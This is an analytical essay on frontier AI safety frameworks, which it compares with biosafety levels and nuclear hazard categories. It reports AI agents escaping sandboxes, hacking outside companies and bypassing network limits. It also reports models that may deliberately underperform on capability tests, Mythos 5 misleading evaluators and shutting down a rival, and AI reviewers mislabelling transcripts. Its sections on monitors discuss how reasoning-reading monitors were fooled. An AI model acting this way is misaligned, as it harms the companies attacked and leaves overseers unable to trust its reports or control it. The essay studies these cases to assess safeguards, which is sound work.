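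The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a model for everyday work, also received a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Eleven weeks earlier, only a single exceptional model had that rating. OpenAI has no level above Critical to mark the next large increase in ability. Outside testers already disagree about how much has changed. According to Mowshowitz, the UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cyber ability, while the testing company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

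OpenAI has begun preparing for the Critical level in biology before it needs to, by developing four scenarios to help it identify the threats and plan safeguards. It may not have much time, because although its own tests showed only slight progress, Sequitur Research, one of the outside evaluators, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That would explain the disagreement, but differences between the tests could too.

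OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching the thresholds OpenAI had imagined then. Three months after the announcement, the company was still using those levels to grade GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI is rewriting its rules for Critical models while several are already on sale, so a strict new rule could force it to withdraw one.

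### Anthropic meets its AI research threshold

Anthropic had to apply its own threshold for AI research. Zinner explains that a doubling in the pace of progress meets the threshold only if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and if the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. A single model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

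The conditions on the doubling prevent a hiring spree from triggering the threshold. They also make the threshold harder to apply, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that the company was less sure of this than before, partly because models had saturated its best tests. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

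In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures in the private version. Both statements are true, but a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September did little to settle the question, since an acceleration of "1.5 times or more" could be above or below two.

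Anthropic's account then changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met but did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

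The consequences were mild. Anthropic's plan for this situation is to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and carry out systematic alignment assessments. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications. Under its 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had not finished defining.

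This gives some support to Williams and Freund's point that a company will declare a threshold more readily if doing so has milder consequences for it. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to be frank, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### The delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of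 its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and no outsider can verify the original date or the new one. The piece accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus would be legally risky. Its stronger criticism is that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough, so the company has set no standard that it could fail.

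Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future systems more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Without a waiting period, a company could use a new model to build its successor before anyone had examined it properly.

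The wait will slow the research only a little. Suppose the previous model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Using the old model for 14 days sets the company back about two days. Even a 90-day wait, the limit Amodei wants the law to allow for, would set it back only about two weeks. The wait mainly gives people time to find problems, so its benefit depends on how many people are looking and whether they can extend it.

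Anthropic also has to decide which research counts as safety work. For example, a better method of training a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more useful. If Anthropic counted work on that method as alignment research, the new model could start on it as soon as it was cleared for internal use.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to recognise that point and then act on it. The old pledge called for a stop if safeguards were missing at a defined level, while this one depends on a change in the company's own beliefs.

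## Whether the upper tiers assume that lower safeguards hold

A developer's filters protect the public only as long as nobody steals the model's weights, because a thief who has copied the weights can run the model without the filters. Many safeguards in the frameworks depend on others in this way. This dependence matters most at the upper levels, where wrongly assuming that another safeguard holds could lead to the worst harm.

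A higher level can *add* to the safeguards below it, rely on them as a *premise*, or be *designed for their failure*. The river town's flood plan could include all three at its highest alert. The council closes the bridge as well as the riverside road, which helps even if some drivers ignore the road closure. It also sends residents to a school behind the flood wall, and the school is safe only while the wall stands. Finally, it moors rescue boats in the high street, where nobody will need them unless the wall breaks.

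If the wall breaks, the closed bridge is still useful and the boats become essential, but people in the school are trapped, even though all three measures look like extra precautions on paper.

### What the frameworks require and what they assume

The table sorts the main clauses of the three frameworks by these relations.

| Clause | Relation to other safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: each ASL keeps the safeguards of the level below and adds more | Adds |
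| Anthropic, 2023: a model that refuses dangerous questions stays in the higher class if a thief could cheaply undo the refusals | Designed for the failure of refusals |
| Anthropic, 2025: ASL-3 deployment needs several layers of defence | Designed for the failure of any one layer |
| Anthropic, 2025: ASL-3 security does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company | Premise: none of them takes the weights |
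| OpenAI, 2025: High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development | Adds |
| OpenAI, 2025: staff can defend large-scale internal use by showing that the model has no access to anything it could damage | Premise: containment holds |
| Google, 2026: security levels 3 and 4 build on the levels below | Adds |
| Google, 2026: a model below every level poses an acceptable risk | Premise: the tests are honest |
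| Google, 2026: reviewers may weigh the chance that someone defeats a safeguard, and the consequences | Considers failure, but requires no measure for it |

Assigning a level does not require assuming that lower safeguards hold. OpenAI would rate Heron Critical for its ability even if every safeguard required at High had failed. The assumptions come in later, when the company argues that Heron is safe enough to use. They are mostly found in clauses about when a risk is acceptable, while clauses about what a company must do mostly add safeguards.

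Google's last clause comes close to planning for failure, but it requires only an estimate. Google's reviewers could conclude that a failure would be terrible but very unlikely, and prepare nothing for it. Google's additive clauses are also loose, since a higher security level "may include" the measures of the one below.

### Stolen weights

Google protects weights partly because theft, or unauthorised changes to them, may let someone remove any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Without filters, a year of public access to Heron would cause 100 units of expected harm. The filters prevent 99 per cent of it, leaving 1 unit. But there is also a 5 per cent chance that someone steals the weights at the start of the year and spreads them, so the expected harm is

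0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 units.

A safety case that covered the filters but left out theft would understate the risk almost sixfold. Even perfect filters would reduce the total risk only to 5 units, so Heron's maker should spend its next million on protecting the weights. Google requires both kinds of safeguard, but for a weapons model it recommends only security level 2+, which does not cover the most capable thieves.

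A model might also copy itself out of the company, and Google's security measures for its AI research levels are partly meant to prevent this. Google still uses RAND's scale for these measures, though it acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for these risks. Measures that keep outsiders out may do little to stop a model that already works inside the company's systems and has permission to change code.

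### Tests that a model can recognise or fail on purpose

Google accepts the risk of a model that its tests place below every level. If the model had deliberately done badly on those tests, that one error would leave Google with no reason to apply any of the safeguards attached to the level the model had actually reached. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which required safeguards in cases of doubt, would have helped only if the model's poor results had looked doubtful.

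In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic checked whether the model was refusing or deliberately underperforming on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic had an AI model look for signs of either in 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts, including some from partly trained versions of the model. It thought a model that held back would probably mention this at least once in its visible reasoning, though not necessarily every time. Mowshowitz thinks this assumption would stop holding exactly when models became dangerous enough for it to matter.

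The strength of the check depends almost entirely on how often a model that held back would mention doing so. If Opus 4.6 had held back in 5 per cent of the transcripts, the sample would have contained about 50 cases. If it had mentioned this half the time, about 25 transcripts would have shown it, and the check would have been very unlikely to miss them all. But if it had mentioned this only once in a hundred times, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) that none of the 50 would have shown it.

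Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for harmful actions, but had not drawn out the model's full ability and had little confidence in the result. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have this ability whatever the test result, since a model that had it would also have a reason to fail the test.

Test recognition also affects tests of behaviour, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone, leading testers to overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for it. This would partly make up for OpenAI's framework having no level for deliberate underperformance. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external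 deployment.

Evidence from real work is harder to fake. Google counts its own rate of progress as evidence of a model's research ability. A model trying to hide that ability would have to underperform for months on tasks whose results its users check. But a company gets this evidence only by using the model, perhaps before it knows which safeguards the model needs.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

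According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

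The test is good evidence about today's models, but it also shows how much the monitoring relies on models revealing their plans in their written reasoning. Monitors that could not see the researcher's thinking were fairly easy to beat. If a future model learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, Anthropic's monitors would be roughly as weak.

There are signs of movement in that direction. In one test, Anthropic gives a model a harmful side task to complete without being noticed. Mowshowitz notes that earlier Claude models tended to give themselves away by mentioning the side task when they had room to think, and that Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this. OpenAI similarly found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol.

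Training can make the problem worse. If the program that scores a model's work also reads the model's reasoning, the model can score better by leaving out incriminating thoughts without changing its behavior. OpenAI's guidelines therefore state that automated graders should not have access to the reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists exposing reasoning to grading pressure among the process failures that Anthropic disclosed in August.

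OpenAI's first layer of monitoring looks for patterns in the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one), so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But other AI systems then review the flagged cases by examining the model's actions and any available reasoning, so a misleading chain of thought could still lead them to dismiss a real alarm.

The reviewers themselves could also fail. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. The scenarios were constructed, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would do this in practice. The question will become more pressing because OpenAI expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

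### Containment during testing

A company has to run a model to test it and test it before classifying it, so the first tests of dangerous abilities tend to take place under controls that suited the previous model. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development once a model has reached Critical, but the test that shows a model has reached that level may happen without them. In 2026, containment failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

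The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability, and the sandbox was the first layer to fail. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the model was rated High at most. People responded slowly. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring beyond high-risk internal deployments and frontier training to more of the work in which models use tools.

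OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with the new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later, so even a slow team could have stopped them.

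The replay is good evidence that the new alarms would have caught this attack, but weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. OpenAI built the system after the incident, when it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Live agents, unlike the recorded ones, might also have noticed the monitoring and changed what they did.

An incident on 20 September tested the new system. A model in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a search task. At that stage, the model would not normally have had a final rating. OpenAI's safety case for the work had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded", according to the company's account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

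The first assumption was false, but the second held. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and the staff were unsure whether it ought to have been stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, nearly three hours after the breach.

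OpenAI's list of premises omits that last step. The safety case covered preventing and detecting an escape, but detection only helps if someone acts on it. In July, a response time of three hours would have left more than a day to spare. In September, the model was using the outside chatbot before anyone intervened, and it did little harm mainly because it was using the chatbot for help with a search.

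OpenAI also reported that its training had already correctly penalised this behaviour. The penalty changes a model's future behaviour but can't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, and the incident led to its 11-day pause.

Anthropic's breaches took longer to come to light. A letter from a member of the US Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that these happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Isolation failed first, and then detection failed too. None of the models had a cyber level, because Anthropic's policy doesn't contain one.

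Three breaches in the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed is about one in 47,000, but this rate is hard to interpret because a correctly isolated test gives the model much less opportunity for a breach. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked which models, dates and kinds of test the review covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

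Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list that includes this letter and notes that Anthropic later walked it back. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them. The models may have thought the companies were part of the exercise, or they may have known the companies were real and attacked them anyway. Better isolation might be enough in the first case, but the second would also be evidence against the models' alignment.

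### Why independent layers matter

If three layers of protection each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. This calculation does not hold when one event can defeat several layers, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

The *beta-factor model* is a simple correction. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that strikes every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is approximately

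βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

If a tenth of failures are shared, three layers fail together with a probability of 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 per cent. The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that all three layers fail separately at the same time. The total is about eleven times the figure for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures.

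A fourth layer would therefore reduce the chance of total failure only from 1.07 to 1.01 per cent. If the layers were independent, it would cut that chance to a tenth of its previous value. Halving the share of common failures would reduce the chance to 0.59 per cent with only three layers. A company that wants to improve its defences should look for what its existing layers have in common before adding another.

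The model has serious limits. In engineering, *β* usually comes from long records of similar parts, such as pumps, and nobody has such records for AI safeguards. The model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, although a real one might defeat two and leave the third intact. It treats failures as random, but an attacker or a capable AI model may look for the one weakness that defeats everything. *β* may also rise from one generation of AI models to the next. An AI model that can mislead whoever reads its written reasoning could defeat the monitor and the alignment tests together, even if they had failed separately for its predecessor. Counting the remaining barriers, as nuclear plants do in an emergency, has the same problem.

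Using many copies of one model can also lead to common-cause failure. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each agent had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining, about 12 would have done so. The 1 per cent is invented, so the gap can't be used to calculate *β*, but it is a reason not to treat 1,200 agents as 1,200 separate tests of a safeguard.

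Anthropic has disclosed a clear case of one fault disabling two safeguards against biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers introduced in May 2025 did not cover contractor traffic until April 2026. A setting intended only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both the blocking and the logging, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 vetted contractors used the affected platforms.

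Blocking, which prevents misuse, and logging, which helps people notice it, were nominally separate layers, but a single failure disabled both for the contractors' traffic. This meant that *β* in the formula was 1, and that there was no record to reveal the failure. The response took 11 months, even though the models were at the right level throughout and Anthropic had listed the right safeguards.

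Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. People read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. This is reassuring about the contractors, who were vetted, but it is not evidence that the safeguards worked. Anthropic sensibly concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems it did not know about.

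### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, though the classifiers had been off there for nine months. Anthropic therefore relied on the classifiers in its assessment without checking everywhere they were supposed to work.

The August report, published after Anthropic had found the gap, runs to 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic treated misalignment more formally than the report's other two subjects, automated research and chemical and biological weapons. To rate the risk of misalignment as low, Anthropic needs some combination of these claims:

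1. Its tests give a fair picture of the model's abilities and inclinations.
2. The model is not inclined towards serious sabotage.
3. Monitors would notice an attempt at sabotage.
4. Staff would stop it before the damage became catastrophic.

How the claims fit together matters as much as how likely each one is. If each of the four claims has an independent 90 per cent chance of being true and the argument needs all of them, it has only a 66 per cent chance of holding. But the first two claims can support a low rating on their own, and so can the last two. If either pair is enough, the chance rises to 96 per cent.

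That improvement depends on the pairs being independent, but they share a weakness. Anthropic relies on readable reasoning both to detect deliberate underperformance in tests and to catch sabotage in use. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the reasoning was misleading enough to undermine both pairs, the argument could be at most 95 per cent reliable, however strong the other evidence was. If the argument failed, Anthropic would lose its reason for confidence, but sabotage would not necessarily occur.

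The August evidence is mixed on all four claims. The @IT report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work. In another test, several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. The tests used extreme conditions designed to bring out bad behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how the model acts in ordinary use, but they make it harder to maintain that the model has no such tendencies.

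The same article reports Anthropic's concern that models may have abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss, and may be able to make their actions less visible to monitors. METR's test inside Anthropic supports the third claim as long as the models' reasoning stays readable. Staff cannot stop what they have not noticed, so the test breaches are evidence against the fourth.

Anthropic thought the evidence could still support its old rating of "very low", but raised the rating to "low" mainly because it had become less certain. This was a reasonable way to treat doubt, though readers have to guess what probability each label stands for.

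Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. Mythos 5 judged the report mostly candid, but wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and criticised the omission of the most informative incident. Anthropic published the review and called the criticism fair. The model's praise is weak evidence of the report's honesty because it was reviewing a report about itself. Its criticisms are more useful because people with access to the same documents can check them.

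METR is a more independent reviewer, but its review of the August report covered automated research, not the argument about misalignment. It agreed that the risk from automated research was low but questioned the methodology, and it had taken a similar view of the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even after METR had seen the redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

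METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) covered an earlier and narrower document, Anthropic's February report on sabotage risk from a single model. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision, which it expected Anthropic to publish in substantially the same form. Such a review is useful partly because it leads to corrections before anyone relies on the argument.

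A reviewer can have its own reasons to think a risk is low, such as having watched the models fail at hard tasks. But if METR accepts the conclusion and not the argument, Anthropic cannot simply reuse the argument for a more capable model. The next model might succeed at those tasks, and the weaknesses METR found would then matter.

### OpenAI's case for layered protection

OpenAI said on 18 November that it uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The July break-in had convinced the company not to rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

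OpenAI also changes which safeguards it relies on most as a model moves towards release. During training, when it knows least about the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, an arrangement designed for the case where alignment fails. In deployment, the model needs wider access to be useful, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. The deployment safeguards therefore increasingly assume that the model is aligned, at the stage when it has the most access.

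The September incident supports part of OpenAI's case. One layer failed and another caught the failure within minutes, which is better than what happened in July. But the quick alert would not have helped if nobody had stopped the run, and OpenAI aimed its remedies at the steps that had failed. It added blocking controls at two independent layers and built Control Room. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that Control Room does not depend on the research job to obey an instruction to stop. This makes the control more independent, because a fault inside the job is less likely to disable it too.

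Other layers are less independent than they look. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to access the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This test is demanding if the models try their hardest, but if they held back, OpenAI would overestimate its containment. The AI reviewers might miss the problem because they came from the same model family as the models being tested and had similar training.

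Outside evaluators could help, since they use different methods and have less reason to share OpenAI's assumptions. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests. But all three will depend on OpenAI for access to models, logs and staff. If a faulty setting stopped the logging, as happened at Anthropic, the evaluators would be missing those records too.

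## Biosafety levels and nuclear hazard categories

In 1984, US health agencies published their first manual of biosafety levels, which Anthropic later used as the model for its AI Safety Levels. The Department of Energy has sorted its nuclear facilities into hazard categories since 1992. Both systems have a much longer record than any AI framework, including accidents that official investigators examined in detail.

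### The four biosafety levels

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) jointly publish the current US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which has four biosafety levels (BSLs).

| Level | Typical organisms | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Those that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Good basic practice, a sink and an open bench |
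| BSL-2 | Those that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Special training, restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Those that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | A cabinet or similar enclosure for all work with live material, two sets of doors, and air that flows inwards |
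| BSL-4 | Exotic ones that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or air-fed suits, an isolated zone, and decontamination of everything that leaves |

Each biosafety level includes the practices of the levels below it. A scientist in an air-fed suit at BSL-4 still follows the BSL-1 rules for handling needles.

To choose a level, staff first assess how easily the organism infects people, how ill it makes them, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. Many laboratories use four *risk groups* to summarise these properties. Staff then consider the planned work, because growing litres of a bacterium is more dangerous than examining a small sample. The same organism can therefore need different levels for different work. For the bacterium that causes scrub typhus, US guidance recommends BSL-2 for procedures that don't multiply it and BSL-3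 for other work with infectious material, according to *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections*. A biosafety officer or committee reviews the choice of level.

The levels grew out of worries in the 1970s about infections among laboratory staff and the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. In 1974, CDC grouped organisms into four classes, with stricter containment for each. Scientists discussed the safety of DNA experiments at the Asilomar Conference in California in 1975, and NIH issued rules the next year with four levels of physical containment. Also in 1976, the microbiologist Robert Pike counted 3,921 laboratory infections, about 4.4 per cent of them fatal, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. His count is good evidence that laboratories needed better precautions, but it doesn't show how well the levels have worked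 since, because without the number of people at work there is no infection rate to compare with later decades.

### Nuclear hazard categories

A nuclear hazard category depends mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far the harm from a release could reach. The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) has three categories, and category 1 is the most dangerous:

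- *Category 1.* A release could have significant consequences beyond the site. This category includes research and production reactors of 20 megawatts or more.
- *Category 2.* A release could have significant consequences elsewhere on the site, or an accidental nuclear chain reaction is possible.
- *Category 3.* A release could have significant consequences only nearby.

The department sets the thresholds for categories 2 and 3 by calculating how much material would produce a given radiation dose. The category 3 threshold is the amount that, if it escaped, would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem. The category 2 threshold is the amount that would give a person just under 300 metres away 1 rem. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, including from medical scans. For caesium-137, which some medical and industrial equipment contains, the thresholds are 0.711 grams for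 category 3 and 239 grams for category 2.

Many facilities hold several substances, so the department divides the amount of each, *Q*, by its threshold, *T*, and adds up the results:

Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + …

The facility reaches the category if the total is at least 1. Suppose a storeroom holds 0.4 grams of caesium-137 and 0.1 grams of cobalt-60, which has a category 3 threshold of 0.256 grams. The total is 0.56 + 0.39 = 0.95, so the storeroom is below category 3 and exempt from the federal rules on safety analysis. If a delivery adds 0.05 grams of cobalt-60, the total rises to 1.15 and the storeroom enters category 3, although it holds less than the threshold amount of either substance. It would need more than 400 times as much material to reach category 2.

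The contractor who runs the storeroom must now analyse its hazards formally. A checklist of "what if" questions is enough for many category 3 facilities, while a complex chemical plant may need a study of how each part could fail. Category 3 requires less analysis than category 2, so staff at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent US watchdog, have warned that analysts could miss controls a facility needs if its category is too low. They were objecting to a directive from the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme. They thought the directive made unjustified assumptions about how the lungs absorb radioactive material, and such assumptions can change a facility's category even though the scale is based on physics.

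The department grades the hazard before accounting for safeguards, much as OpenAI now grades a model's ability. Analysts have to assume all preventive and protective controls are absent. They can consider the material's amount, form and location, and whether a fire could reach it, but they can't count sprinklers as protection. The department also advises them not to dismiss a physically possible operating accident just because they estimate its probability at less than one in a million per year.

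Some exceptions do rely on containment. A facility can exclude material in sealed capsules that meet standards for heat and impact. It must keep records showing that each capsule still meets the standards and have a procedure for leaks. Like many clauses in AI frameworks, the exception rests on a premise, but the department states the premise openly and specifies the evidence a facility must maintain to support it.

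A contractor can also categorise two buildings separately if they would react to an accident independently, and this may put each in a lower category. In the initial screening, buildings don't qualify if they share a ventilation system or process pipes, or if a fire in one could make the other fail. The contractor can use this rule to test for common-cause failure without estimating probabilities.

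The department also lets a facility move to a lower category if analysis shows that less material would escape than the department assumed when setting its thresholds. For example, the category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies (a unit of radioactivity), on the assumption that half of it would escape. If the material is in a form from which only 1 per cent would escape, the threshold can rise fiftyfold to 600 curies, unless direct radiation sets a lower limit. The department has to approve any move below category 3, and the contractor has to check that the decision is still valid if the work or the material changes. By contrast, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI decide for themselves when to relax a safeguard.

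### Anthrax at CDC, 2014

On 5 June 2014, a scientist in CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax, to test a machine that identifies bacteria quickly. CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* records that the scientist did this at BSL-3. Staff at BSL-2 were going to use the extracts, so the scientist first had to kill the bacteria with a chemical.

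To check that the chemical had killed the bacteria, the scientist took samples after ten minutes of treatment and put them on plates where any survivors could grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours. The rest of the extracts, which had by then spent 24 hours in the chemical, went to the BSL-2 laboratories. On 13 June, a scientist noticed growth on the anthrax plate.

CDC first announced that about 75 staff might have been exposed, according to Infection Control Today's *CDC Lab Determines Possible Staff Exposure to Anthrax* (2014). An agency official later told Reuters the number was 84. Staff in the lower-level laboratories had not worn the protective gear that live anthrax requires, and CDC offered antibiotics as a precaution. CDC concluded that exposure to live bacteria was extremely unlikely but not impossible, and nobody fell ill, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *CDC releases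 report on anthrax incident* (2014).

The growth on the plate proves that the 24-hour check could miss living anthrax, and the scientist had relied on that check to send the extracts out. The extracts themselves may still have been dead, because they had spent far longer in the chemical than the sample on the plate. CDC blamed the incident mainly on the lack of a written plan that senior staff had reviewed.

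Each laboratory used the right biosafety level for what its staff believed they were handling. BSL-2 was adequate only if the work at BSL-3 had killed the bacteria, and the BSL-2 staff trusted that it had. An AI company relies on earlier work in a similar way when it tests a model under tight controls and then lets employees use it under looser ones.

CDC's response was an example of graded readiness. According to ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident*, the agency barred the laboratory from working with the most dangerous organisms until a series of reviews and approvals was complete. It also began an agency-wide review of methods for killing dangerous organisms and made a single point accountable for laboratory safety.

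### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

The Institute for Animal Health and the company Merial both worked with live foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright in southern England, the institute for small-scale research and Merial to make vaccine. Both worked under Category 4, Britain's strictest containment level for animal diseases. In August 2007, the disease broke out among cattle at two nearby farms.

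The government asked a group of experts to investigate. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) reported very little doubt that the virus had come from Pirbright. Merial and the institute had both been using the strain, which experts did not believe was circulating in nature. The outbreak virus differed genetically from Merial's at five positions and from the institute's at six, and a difference of one position was too small to identify the source with confidence.

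Investigators were mainly concerned about the drains, and found no defects in the laboratories' air filters or other major safety features. Each organisation disinfected its liquid waste and sent it into pipes that joined on the way to a shared treatment plant, where caustic soda was supposed to kill any remaining virus. Government inspectors knew that live virus might enter the pipes, so they counted the drains as part of Category 4 containment. But the pipes were old and very likely leaked waste before it reached the treatment plant.

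The weakness was much more serious at Merial, which was growing 12,000 litres of the virus, than at the institute, which used small amounts. If each litre held a billion virus particles and disinfection killed all but one in a million, a 10-millilitre research sample would leave 10 live particles and Merial's 12,000 litres would leave 12 million. The concentration and survival rate are invented, but the ratio between the two results depends only on the volumes. Both organisations had the same Category 4 label, whereas nuclear hazard categories take quantity into account automatically.

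The institute, Merial and the government had discussed replacing the pipes for years but had not found the money. Merial's site director agreed that its waste probably contained live virus, but the institute's biosafety officer did not seem to know this. The government department that licensed and inspected the institute also paid for about 65 per cent of its work, which Spratt thought could look like a conflict of interest.

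Merial had nevertheless met its duty to treat waste before sending it to the shared plant, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). An organisation can follow its own rules and still contribute to a failure in a shared system. Applying the US rule on shared pipes would have revealed the connection at once, but new drains would still have needed funding.

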